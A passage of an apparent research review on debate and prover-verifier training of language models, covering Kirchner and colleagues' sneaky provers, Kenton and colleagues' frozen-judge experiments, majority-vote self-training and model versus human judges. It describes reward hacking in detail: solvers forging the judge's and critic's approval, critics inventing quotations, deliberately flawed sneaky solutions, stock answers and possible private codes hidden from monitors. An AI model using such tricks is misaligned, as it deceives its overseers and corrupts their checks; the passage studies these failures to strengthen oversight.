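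The same reply describes an earlier run in which the judge did not learn. The debater learned to exploit this judge's preference for a particular opening. It began its arguments for wrong answers by conceding that the right answer might seem correct "at first glance". Training the judge in parallel made this exploitation "a nonissue". The judge may have learned to ignore the phrase, or it may have learned that a debater who uses it is usually defending the wrong answer. In the second case, the phrase would briefly have signaled a wrong answer, until the debater stopped using it.

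### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment, training models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths. One model plays both prover roles, depending on its prompt. In the sneaky role, it is prompted to write a detailed and coherent solution with a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The verifier in the main experiment is much smaller, and its initial training (pretraining) used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

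The experimenters enlarged an existing set of problems with 100,000 synthetic ones and divided the total in half, so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same problem. Each round then had four steps:

1. Collect right and wrong solutions in equal numbers. In the first round, they all come from the original prover. In later rounds, solutions from the previous rounds' provers replace some of these.
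2. Train a verifier on the collection, starting from its original weights.
3. Freeze this verifier and train a prover in both roles, again starting from the original weights.
4. Stop when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful role's right ones, and use the new prover's solutions in later collections.

The verifier learns by comparing two solutions to the same problem. In the usual form of this method, it minimises

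−log σ(V(x, z⁺) − V(x, z⁻)),

where V is its score, z⁺ is a right solution to problem x, z⁻ is a wrong one, and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the right solution scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13. A second term keeps the scores from growing too large.

The prover's reward depends on v, how far a solution's score is above the average for other solutions to the same problem in the same role.

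| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with an above-average score | v | −v |
| Wrong, with an above-average score | −v | v |
| Right or wrong, with an average score or lower | −1 | −1 |

This reward differs from the one in the equilibrium theorem, where a solution that fits the prover's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't. Here, a helpful prover loses 1 for a correct but unconvincing solution and only 0.4 for a wrong one that scores 0.4 above average. Kirchner and colleagues chose this version because it worked better in practice. They also used a small KL penalty.

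Over the rounds, the sneaky role needed more and more training to produce convincing wrong solutions. In round 1, one high-scoring solution discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the relatives of women who sell it. By round 3, a wrong solution could look normal apart from one step. In a problem about painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon, the prover wrote that this required 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875. The solution therefore rounded up to four gallons instead of three, which made the share for each of the two flatmates $100 instead of $75.

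The experimenters also trained new provers solely to fool each verifier. These provers generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack on verifiers from after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4.

This is some evidence against a simple private code, because an attacker could copy any common word that reliably raised the verifier's score. But the attackers might not have found a rare or complicated signal.

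### Telling the provers apart by style

Kirchner and colleagues found conditions in which a code could develop. Most correct solutions in the verifier's later training data come from the helpful role, and most wrong ones from the sneaky role. If the two roles write in different styles, the verifier can predict correctness from style without checking the maths.

To measure this risk, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. They scored it by the probability that it would rank a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The score was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed close to 0.5 throughout the last round.

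Another reward gave a solution the verifier's score if it fit its role and −2 otherwise. This reward matches the theorem more closely, but the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool, and the two roles' styles remained easy to tell apart. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the roles settled into distinct styles quickly, which left the verifier with little incentive to learn about correctness.

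The small model shows that a stylistic cue was available, but not that the verifier relied on it. Still, an opponent does not guarantee that shared marks disappear. The sneaky role's reward must lead it to copy the helpful role's style, and a reward that satisfies the theorem may not do this during training.

### How well people could check the solutions

The human study compared the helpful prover with a model trained only to get right answers. That model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible.

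The experimenters asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, giving them 45 seconds for each. The solutions came from the helpful prover at the end of each round, the original prover, and the correctness-only model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. Each model contributed at most one right and one wrong solution per problem. They left out problems that yielded only right or only wrong solutions, which removed about a third of the problems in each round.

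Participants worked for at most four hours, without calculators or scratch paper, and did not find out whether their judgments were right. Excluding four people who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgments.

People became less accurate and slower at judging the correctness-only model's solutions. With the helpful prover, their accuracy and speed improved from round to round, and by the end they could check its solutions as well as those of the original prover. The paper gives the human accuracies in charts, without stating the numbers. The helpful prover was much more accurate than the original prover but less accurate than the correctness-only model, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

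The study measures whether people can check arithmetic quickly, which is only part of legibility. Participants were told to be lenient about language, so somewhat ungrammatical solutions would not necessarily have lowered the results. The study also could not detect an extra signal that did not interfere with reading, such as a choice between "hence" and "therefore" that carried information only for the verifier.

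The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. Kirchner and colleagues state in their abstract that people became worse at judging them as training progressed, but this comes from a pilot study with 10 people and a one-minute limit. They describe the pilot as potentially flawed because participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have lowered their accuracy in later rounds even if the solutions had not become harder to judge.

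### Why legibility may have carried over to people

The theory gives no reason to expect this result, because a prover and verifier could recode every solution and earn the same reward. The best clue is the correctness-only model, whose solutions became unintelligible even though it started from the same weights and had the same KL penalty. Pretraining on human text and a light penalty were therefore not enough to keep solutions intelligible, and something about training with the verifier probably helped. However, the runs did not all stop at the same point, so some of the difference could be due to the amount of training.

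| Possible cause | What the experimenters varied | Human evidence on that variation |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier in addition to correct answers | Removed the verifier | Main study |
| A verifier weaker than the prover | Used verifiers with between 1/10,000 of the prover's compute and the same amount | Pilot study, for the verifier of equal size |
| A sneaky prover | Removed both roles and rewarded only the verifier's score | Pilot study |
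| Pretraining on human proofs | Removed the extra maths fine-tuning, but not general pretraining | None |
| Ground-truth labels | Nothing | None |
| Restarting both models each round | Nothing | None |

The results suggest that a moderately weak verifier works best. Training became unstable when the verifier had 1/10,000 of the prover's compute. In this run, one solution to a problem about the age of Shawna's father repeated phrases about "useful notations", turned the ages into dollars and gave the answer as 385. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the prover trained with it wrote solutions that were accurate but hard to read.

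A weak verifier may help because it needs short steps it can check, as a person with only 45 seconds to check a solution does, whereas a stronger verifier can do without the working. Kirchner and colleagues also suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. They could not rule out that the very small and very large verifiers would have worked with other training settings.

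In the test without a sneaky role, the prover was rewarded only with the verifier's score, and the pilot found no significant change in human accuracy over three rounds. But this version also removed the prover's direct incentive to be correct, so it does not isolate the effect of an opponent.

Training went much the same way without the maths fine-tuning. But these models had still learned from large amounts of human text, and nobody judged the legibility of their solutions, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if a prover started without human language.

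Restarting the models could matter as much as any of these causes. Suppose the first helpful prover happens to write "hence" mostly in correct solutions. The next verifier can learn this from the collected solutions, but the next prover restarts from its original weights and has to learn the habit again. A convention can therefore pass between rounds only through the verifier's training data. Seeded iterated learning may have limited drift in the translation networks for a similar reason.

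Within each round, the prover trains against a frozen verifier, so the more immediate danger is that the prover will exploit the verifier. If both models kept their weights and continued to adapt, they would have more time to develop private usages. Kirchner and colleagues did not compare their setup with continuous joint training, so their results may not apply to it.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

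Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could turn its reasoning into a legible explanation. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver to get right answers and froze it. A translator then rewrote each solution in a form meant to be easy to check, without changing the answer. In its sneaky role, the translator received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

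The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. Training used 16,000 maths problems, half for the verifier and half for the other models. It ran for eight rounds with a light KL penalty. As in the earlier experiment, the translator and verifier restarted from their base weights each round. The verifier trained on outputs from all rounds so far, weighting each round twice as heavily as the one before.

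| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation could hardly reduce accuracy. The arrangement worked as intended, but Kim and Lee did no human study, so the result does not show how legible the translations were. They observed that translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

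One of their examples shows why a shorter explanation isn't necessarily easier to check. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translation states that 42 books went out yesterday and 126 today, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation has the same two steps but answers 126, so a reader has to add the numbers to tell which answer is right. That's easy here, but if this happened with harder problems, the verifier would have to solve the crucial step itself.

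The reward could also encourage the faithful translator to signal when the solver is wrong. In those cases, a faithful translation loses more reward the further its score rises above average, though it also loses 2 if its score is average or lower. A faithful translator that can recognise the solver's mistakes therefore benefits from making those explanations less convincing. It could do so by exposing the error, or by adopting a style the verifier has learned to distrust. The sneaky translator would have reason to avoid that style, so the opponent might not remove the signal.

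The score of 22.3% probably exaggerates the legibility tax. Kim and Lee report that the score fell by 34.7 points in their experiment, compared with 20 points, from 80% to 60%, in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game used different models, a different reinforcement learning algorithm and a different loss function for the verifier, and it stopped after four rounds. Their prover also had to write its proof without first working through the problem privately, which they acknowledge could be another main cause of the drop.

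Separating the solver from the translator has a drawback for oversight, because the translation can be a valid proof without reflecting how the solver reached its answer. That may be acceptable for maths, where a valid proof is enough, but it is less reassuring if people want to know why a model chose an action. However, Kirchner and colleagues warn that training the solver's own reasoning to look legible could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

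### A generator and verifier that keep their weights

*RL Tango* (2025), from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, comes closer to continuous joint training. It uses reinforcement learning to train a generator and a verifier in alternation. The generator solves problems in steps, and the verifier labels each step and then the whole solution as correct or incorrect.

The verifier earns 1 if its final verdict matches the ground truth, plus a bonus for following the required format. It receives no labels for individual steps. The generator earns 1 for a right answer. It also gains 1/K for each of its K steps that the verifier approves and loses 1/K for each step it doesn't. Dividing by K means a solution with ten approved steps earns no more than a solution with five.

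At first, the verifier collapsed into calling every solution incorrect, because most of the generator's early solutions were wrong. If 90% of solutions are wrong, for example, a verifier can be 90% accurate without reading them. The experimenters fixed this by weighting each class in inverse proportion to the square root of its size. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one. The verifier's rule ignored what the solutions said, but it came from unbalanced data and required no shared code between the verifier and the generator.

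A code could develop more easily in the verdicts on individual steps, because the generator benefits when the verifier approves a step but the labels cover only the final verdict. The two models could start treating some phrase as a sign of a good step, as long as the final verdict remained accurate. There is no sneaky generator to copy the phrase, although the generator's own wrong solutions could contain it.

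The trained verifier scored highest among the compared methods on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in the steps of solutions. It did especially well on the hardest problems, where it beat a model with 72 billion parameters, though its own base model had 7 billion. Its own generator did not write the test's solutions, so the test works like cross-play for the verifier. A verifier that recognised only its partner's habits would probably have done poorly, so the result counts against a purely private code between the two.

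The generator also scored higher than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, by an average of 25.5% on five competition-level maths tests and 7.3% on four other reasoning tests. These scores depend on the final answers, so they do not measure whether people could follow the generator's solutions.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) extend the prover-verifier game to several rounds of messages and to more than one prover or verifier. The verifier learns from labelled examples how to question the prover. They show that the match Anil and colleagues found between equilibria and valid proofs no longer holds in general when the restrictions on strategies are relaxed. They test several protocols on a graph comparison problem and, using language models, on checking whether code meets its specification.

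Some of their protocols are "zero-knowledge", which means that the verifier learns only that a claim is true. Such a proof can protect secret information, but by design it doesn't show why the claim holds. This is an extreme case of checking an answer without understanding it. In theory, a longer exchange lets a weak verifier check harder claims, but it also gives the models more messages that can take on meanings only they share.

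### A prover and estimator that barely learned

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a form of debate meant to stop a dishonest debater from hiding an error in a claim that is too hard to check. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses the subclaim where the estimator seems most mistaken and splits it again. This repeats until a subclaim is simple enough for an outside source to check.

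The experiments used questions about long passages, first with models of 1 billion parameters and then with models of 3 and 8 billion. The "ground truth" for subclaims came from gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, which checked each final claim several times and took a majority vote. The estimator, which is the judge, learned from those verdicts at every iteration. Its loss was the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one). An estimator that always answers 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. The prover was trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and updated only once every five iterations, or about 20 times in a run of 100.

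The prover's behaviour hardly changed during training, as the KL divergence between the trained prover and its original model stayed almost flat. Its average reward was mostly negative, and the estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 without a clear upward trend. Guan and Hou remark that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. These results suggest a simpler failure than the one described in the abstract, which states that the models converged on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or collapsed into uninformative equilibria.

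A prover that has barely changed has had little opportunity to learn a new code or a new way to exploit its judge. The estimator could have learned to read habits the prover already had, but then its accuracy should have risen. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities were close to 0.5 at every level, even though it could read the passage. Poor performance also doesn't show that the models reached an equilibrium, which would require evidence that neither could gain by changing its strategy alone.

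Some subclaims in the same transcript are only loosely related to the claim they should support. This resembles language drift, but small models are often bad at breaking down an argument, and the flat KL divergence suggests that training did not cause the problem. Comparing the subclaims with those of the untrained model would show whether training made them less coherent.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure was structural and not merely a matter of scale. They also list small models, shallow debates and noisy labels as limitations, and the 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations. A mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn is plausible, but this experiment cannot separate it from those practical problems. Guan and Hou propose first obtaining reliable labels and coherent subclaims, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities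 improve. They would resume joint training only after that, with slower prover updates and a stronger KL penalty.

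## Language models trained without answer labels: frozen judges and self-judging

Without answer labels like those Kirchner and colleagues used, the reward must come from a judge's opinion. Training arguers against a frozen judge shows how much reward they can gain by exploiting its existing errors. This provides a baseline for the harder case where the judge also changes.

### A solver alone with a frozen judge

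Kenton and colleagues trained a solver of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of a held-out set of problems. The solver started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so for most of training a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

The baseline had no critic. The solver reasoned in private and then wrote a visible solution, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour. This reward kept rising during training, but the solver's accuracy rose and then fell.

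The experimenters tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. A judge that accepts nearly everything gets a low MCC, even if most of its verdicts are right. Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 690 of those but also 270 of the 300 wrong ones. It is right 72% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.20. In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training.

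The solver's most common trick was to write comments in its solution as if it were the judge or an opposing critic. About 90% of its outputs did this when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed.

One late solution is to a problem about a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss delivers letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver treated letter 9 as always arriving after lunch and being typed first, so it counted only the sets of letters 1 to 7 that could remain on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128. But if k of those seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order, or the secretary may already have typed it. The right total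 is Σ C(7, k)(k + 2) = 704.

Below its answer, the solver added comments in the critic's name saying the logic was sound, comments in the judge's name saying the count was correct, and the words "Easy win". Its text ended with unfinished lines about being rewarded. The judge restated the argument and accepted it, although the experimenters had told it to ignore persuasive language.

The forged approval is not a convention between solver and judge, since the judge never adapted to it, but the solver's language did drift. Much of the text reads like private notes that leaked into the visible answer. The frozen judge did not penalize this style, so training did not discourage it. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the run. Its weights never changed, so the solver must have learned to write solutions that prompted a shallower check.

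Tricks like this spread easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on correct answers instead, the reward was much lower on new problems than on training problems, especially with only a fifth of the data. The gap was much smaller with a model judge. They attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. If so, a model could learn a trick from the few problems where it works and then use it on all of them.

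Two attempts to help the judge without using a critic made matters worse. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then declined more quickly.

### What a critic added

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as the critic, which read the visible solution and earned the share of votes the solver lost.

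| Source of the solver's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. The gain is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their estimated 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak is too confident, because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They attach more importance to what happened after the peak, when the solver's accuracy levelled off with a critic instead of falling, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Developers without labels cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that stays accurate even if they train for too long.

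Some of this stability could come from the training settings. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that changes more slowly would take longer to find the judge's weak spots. But slow training probably doesn't explain all of the stability, since the late solver in debate did not impersonate the judge as the baseline solver did. When the experimenters paired solvers and critics from slightly different points in training, neither side clearly improved after about 40% of the run.

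One of the two things the critic learned was to point out steps that the solver had skipped or not justified, which often convinced the judge. In one problem, the solver had to minimise a product of two sums and answered with the lowest value that satisfied a necessary condition. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that no positive numbers could reach that value, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

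The critic's other habit was quibbling, for example over whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. This rarely won a majority of the votes. In one debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution was inconsistent about a sequence that begins with zero. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the claim.

Instructions had little lasting effect on how critics and solvers behaved. One prompt asked the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another asked for the strongest case against the solver. Critics trained with either prompt often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and they ended up behaving the same way. Conceding when a solution was correct would have helped the judge, but it reduced the critic's reward, so training removed the behavior. A solver told to give convincing wrong answers soon ignored the instruction, because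 correct answers won more votes.

Debate helped only when the critic learned alongside the solver. In preliminary tests, the solver did no better with a frozen critic, or with rules that allowed a draw, than with the judge alone.

### Why the critique had to be short

All of these results depend on limiting the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with every extra word. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, probably because right and wrong solutions both received almost no reward, so the solver had little to learn from while the critic's training kept changing the weights they shared.

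The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a solution it has already read. Even when limited to 150 words, it used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy held up. The limit also restricts honest critics, since some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and Kenton and colleagues regard this as an open problem. A word limit would be even less useful against a private code, because even 50 words leave room for a signal that a judge in training could learn to recognise.

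In the post that accompanies the paper, Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic can be acceptable, comparing it to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic, so they care about the critique only as a means of making that answer correct. This argument is reasonable as long as the verdicts stay accurate. But the same plan relies on people to audit the debates, who would have to work from critiques written to mislead.

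Training a critic to persuade the judge of the truth was also hard. In a separate test, the experimenters froze the solver and rewarded the critic using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when that was its only task, but it improved slowly when it had to bring the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its initial assessment. Training the judge as well might make it easier to persuade with good arguments, which is the main appeal of joint training.

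The experimenters then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often accepted these claims. Adding a third turn, in which the solver could reply, raised the solver's accuracy nearly to its level under the ordinary judge with two turns. The solver's replies had flaws too, including capital letters and accusations, but the judge went back to looking at the mathematics.

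### A misled judge and an improving solver

A concurrent project that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own found more exploitation under similar rules. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and its weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was again frozen. The debates used problems from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions, and the results come from a single random seed.

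The critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not they had found a mistake. When each side had two turns, the critic often called the solution correct in its first turn and then wrong in its last, when the solver could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the Llama judge was rejecting many more correct solutions. In a second set of runs, where Qwen was also the judge, the same pattern appeared more slowly.

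The solvers' accuracy nevertheless kept rising. With the Llama judge, it ended between that of a solver facing the judge alone and that of a solver trained on correct answers. Accuracy can rise under these conditions because reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a judge under pressure to reject solutions accepts only 20% of right ones and 5% of wrong ones. Right solutions still receive four times as much reward on average, so training continues to favour them. The forged comments in the Gemini baseline were more harmful because they got wrong solutions accepted, which removed the advantage of being right.

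Both projects therefore show that debate can improve the solver, but their results differ on what happens to the judge. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of problems. Qwen could already solve most of MATH and recognise most mistakes, and the experimenters had to cap its reasoning at 768 tokens to limit its performance. A critic with little left to learn about mathematics can gain mainly by becoming more persuasive.

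The Qwen researchers blame the rules, since their critic always gained from a rejection and always spoke last. But both were also true of Kenton and colleagues' two-turn debate, where the judge performed much better. The length of the critique seems a more likely cause. A cap of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, and the Gemini critic also overwhelmed its judge when it could write at length. The Gemini judge was probably also better at checking the mathematics. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

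### When a model's own majority is the judge

When a model judges itself, training changes the judge too. The simplest version uses a majority vote among the model's answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it gave that answer and 0 otherwise. They updated the model's weights using these rewards, then used the updated model's most common answers to score its solutions to the next problems.

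This resembles debate only distantly, because nobody argues and no judge reads the model's reasoning. It is useful here because almost nothing anchors the verdict except a light KL penalty, which kept the model near its starting point.

The method worked surprisingly well at first. Training on any of three problem sets brought the model's peak accuracy on unseen competition problems to about double that of the original model. For two of the sets, the best result matched training on correct answers. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. The model trained on MATH also collapsed when training continued beyond two passes through the problems.

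After the collapse, the model wrote an essentially random string of tokens followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the problem. Its reward and its distance from the original model rose sharply at the same moment. Always giving the same answer earns the highest possible reward because all 32 solutions then agree.

The stock answer is close to a purely arbitrary convention, since any other answer would have worked equally well if every copy of the model had given it. The working became unreadable because the reward did not depend on it.

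Readable reasoning would not have guaranteed a correct verdict either. In an example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority votes went through the correct steps and then gave the wrong final answer, "0", apparently because the other copies would give it too. Its responses had become short, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) explains part of this with the result that, for a given problem, majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 25% of the time, it ends up always right on that problem, but if those figures are reversed, it ends up always wrong.

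This explains the early gains, since a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt, but it doesn't explain the collapse. If the model settled on its original most common answer to each problem, accuracy would level off at the original model's majority-vote accuracy. Accuracy can fall to nearly zero only if the model carries a stock answer over from one problem to another, which it can do because the same weights handle every problem. The forged approvals in the Gemini baseline spread in a similar way.

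Collapse is common but not universal. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that only one of the small models it tested with majority-vote rewards, a mathematics model training on MATH, remained stable under long training. A general model of the same size, trained on science questions, showed a sudden jump in reward followed by a decline. Rewarding a model for its own confidence made training less stable still, and even the maths model collapsed after about 200 steps.

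*Co-rewarding* trains on original and rephrased versions of each question and avoided the collapse in its experiments. A stock answer would still pass this check because it stays the same when the question is rephrased, so the method probably makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, based on a small set of problems with known answers. That would work, but it requires a few labels.

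Researchers have not settled when training without labels is safe. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority-vote rewards can track training on verified answers, and tries to explain when they can replace it. It also notes that some reported gains may come from test questions in the training data, or from effects that appear even with meaningless rewards, rather than from the votes.

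### One model as questioner, solver and judge

Other methods keep a separate judging step but have the model do it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an early example, a model scored its own responses and trained on those scores over several rounds to get better at following instructions. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three roles at once. A proposer writes questions, a solver answers them, and a judge scores both without being given the correct answers.

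| Role | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| Proposer | One third for the judge's score of the question, one third for the solver's low marks on it, one third for correct formatting |
| Solver | Half for the judge's score of the answer, half for correct formatting |
| Judge | Correct formatting only |

Suppose the judge gives a well-formatted question 0.9 for quality and the solver's answers average 0.2. The proposer's reward is (0.9 + 0.8 + 1)/3 = 0.9. If the solver's answers average 0.9, the reward falls to about 0.67. This pushes the proposer toward questions that seem good but that the solver answers poorly. The system discards any question that scores below 0.7 for quality.

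Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.54% across tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. Their method also beat ordinary imitation training on the same questions with their correct answers. The tests have answers from outside the system, so the model had not merely learned to write answers that it rates highly itself.

The unusual judge reward may be one reason the system did not fail quickly. The judge is not rewarded for generous scores, agreement or accuracy. The training also measures each role's reward against that role's own average, so the solver would gain no advantage if the judge scored every answer more generously. The judge's standards can still shift because all three roles share one set of weights, but nothing pushes them in a particular direction, so the arrangement falls between a frozen judge and a fully trained one. The solver is still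 rewarded for exploiting whatever the judge currently scores highly.

The proposer provides a second check. If the judge began to give every answer full marks, the proposer would lose its reward for difficulty, and training would push it toward questions that still received low marks. In majority voting, by contrast, every copy of the model is rewarded for giving the same stock answer. However, the proposer is rewarded for low marks whether or not they are correct, so it would do just as well with a question on which the judge wrongly marks down a good answer.

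### What retraining the judge would do to each exploit

Neither the Gemini project nor the Qwen project retrained its judge on the debates. The table lists inferences about what would most likely have happened if they had.

| What the arguer does | Judge learns from labels | Judge learns from human verdicts | Judge learns from its own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forges the judge's approval | Stops trusting it | Stops trusting it, as people would probably notice | Trusts it more |
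| Condemns every solution harshly | Learns to ignore the tone | Copies people's own reaction to the tone | Rejects more and more solutions |
| Invents quotations | Learns to look them up | Looks them up only if people did | Continues to believe them |
| Gives a stock answer to everything | Rejects it | Rejects it | Can come to accept it |

Training the judge on answer labels should end the crude tricks. By late training, almost every baseline solution contained forged approval, including the wrong ones, so a judge with access to the answers would learn that the approval didn't indicate a correct solution. Anthropic's trial supports this prediction, because training the judge on labels in parallel with the debater ended the debater's habit of opening with a false concession. The Qwen critics' habit of agreeing first and reversing later should fail for the same reason. But these tasks lack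 labels, and labels would not rule out a code that humans can't read.

Human verdicts are the more realistic anchor. People would probably notice that a solution contained its own favourable review. They would be worse at catching an unjustified shortcut in a hard proof, so training might replace obvious tricks with subtle ones that fool both the judge and the people it learned from. The forged comments reached 90% of outputs within the first 30% of training, so the judge would have had to learn from human verdicts on new solutions several times before then.

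A judge that learns from its own verdicts would turn exploits into conventions. It has already accepted solutions that contained forged approval, so training on those verdicts would make it more likely to accept such solutions again. The solver could then shorten the forgery, perhaps to one approving word, and the judge could learn to accept that word alone. The convention would have started from an existing weakness in the judge, but it would work only between these two models, and a person reading the text would see no reason for the verdict.

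An opponent might not prevent this. A critic can copy an approving word, but the judge could learn to attend only to what the solver writes. If the critic is the stronger side, the pair could settle on constant rejection instead. Because the two rewards always add up to 1, developers who watched only the total would see nothing unusual in either case.

### How far a model judge stands in for a person

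If people's verdicts are the anchor but a model gives most of the verdicts, the model has to respond to arguments roughly as people do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared 507 people and several language models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

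| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes were statistically significant only for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma. People did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer, so having two sides seems to have mattered.

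The comparison is not quite fair, because most models were already accurate before the debate and had little room to improve, while the experimenters had chosen the human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Carro and colleagues therefore also tested the models after instructing them to hold true or false beliefs, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. GPT-4o then gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, compared with 16 for people. The other three proprietary models changed very little. So debate did improve some models' judgments, despite the paper's title.

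The averages hide differences in how the models revised their answers. When the models started with a false belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures may partly measure how closely the models followed instructions, because they were told to hold a view sincerely and also to revise it if the debate gave good reasons.

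The choice of judge would therefore affect what debaters learn in training. An argument that corrects a person's false belief might have no effect on Claude Sonnet 4's verdict, and training on its verdicts would then do little to reinforce that argument. High accuracy alone doesn't show that a model can replace a human judge, because a model that could already answer the question can be right without following the argument. Developers would need to compare human and model verdicts debate by debate, on questions that neither could answer beforehand.

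The problem is probably worse than the experiment shows, because its debaters had not trained against any of the judges. They argued for assigned statements and had no chance to learn which phrases persuaded a particular model. After training, the difference between what persuades the model and what persuades people could be much larger.

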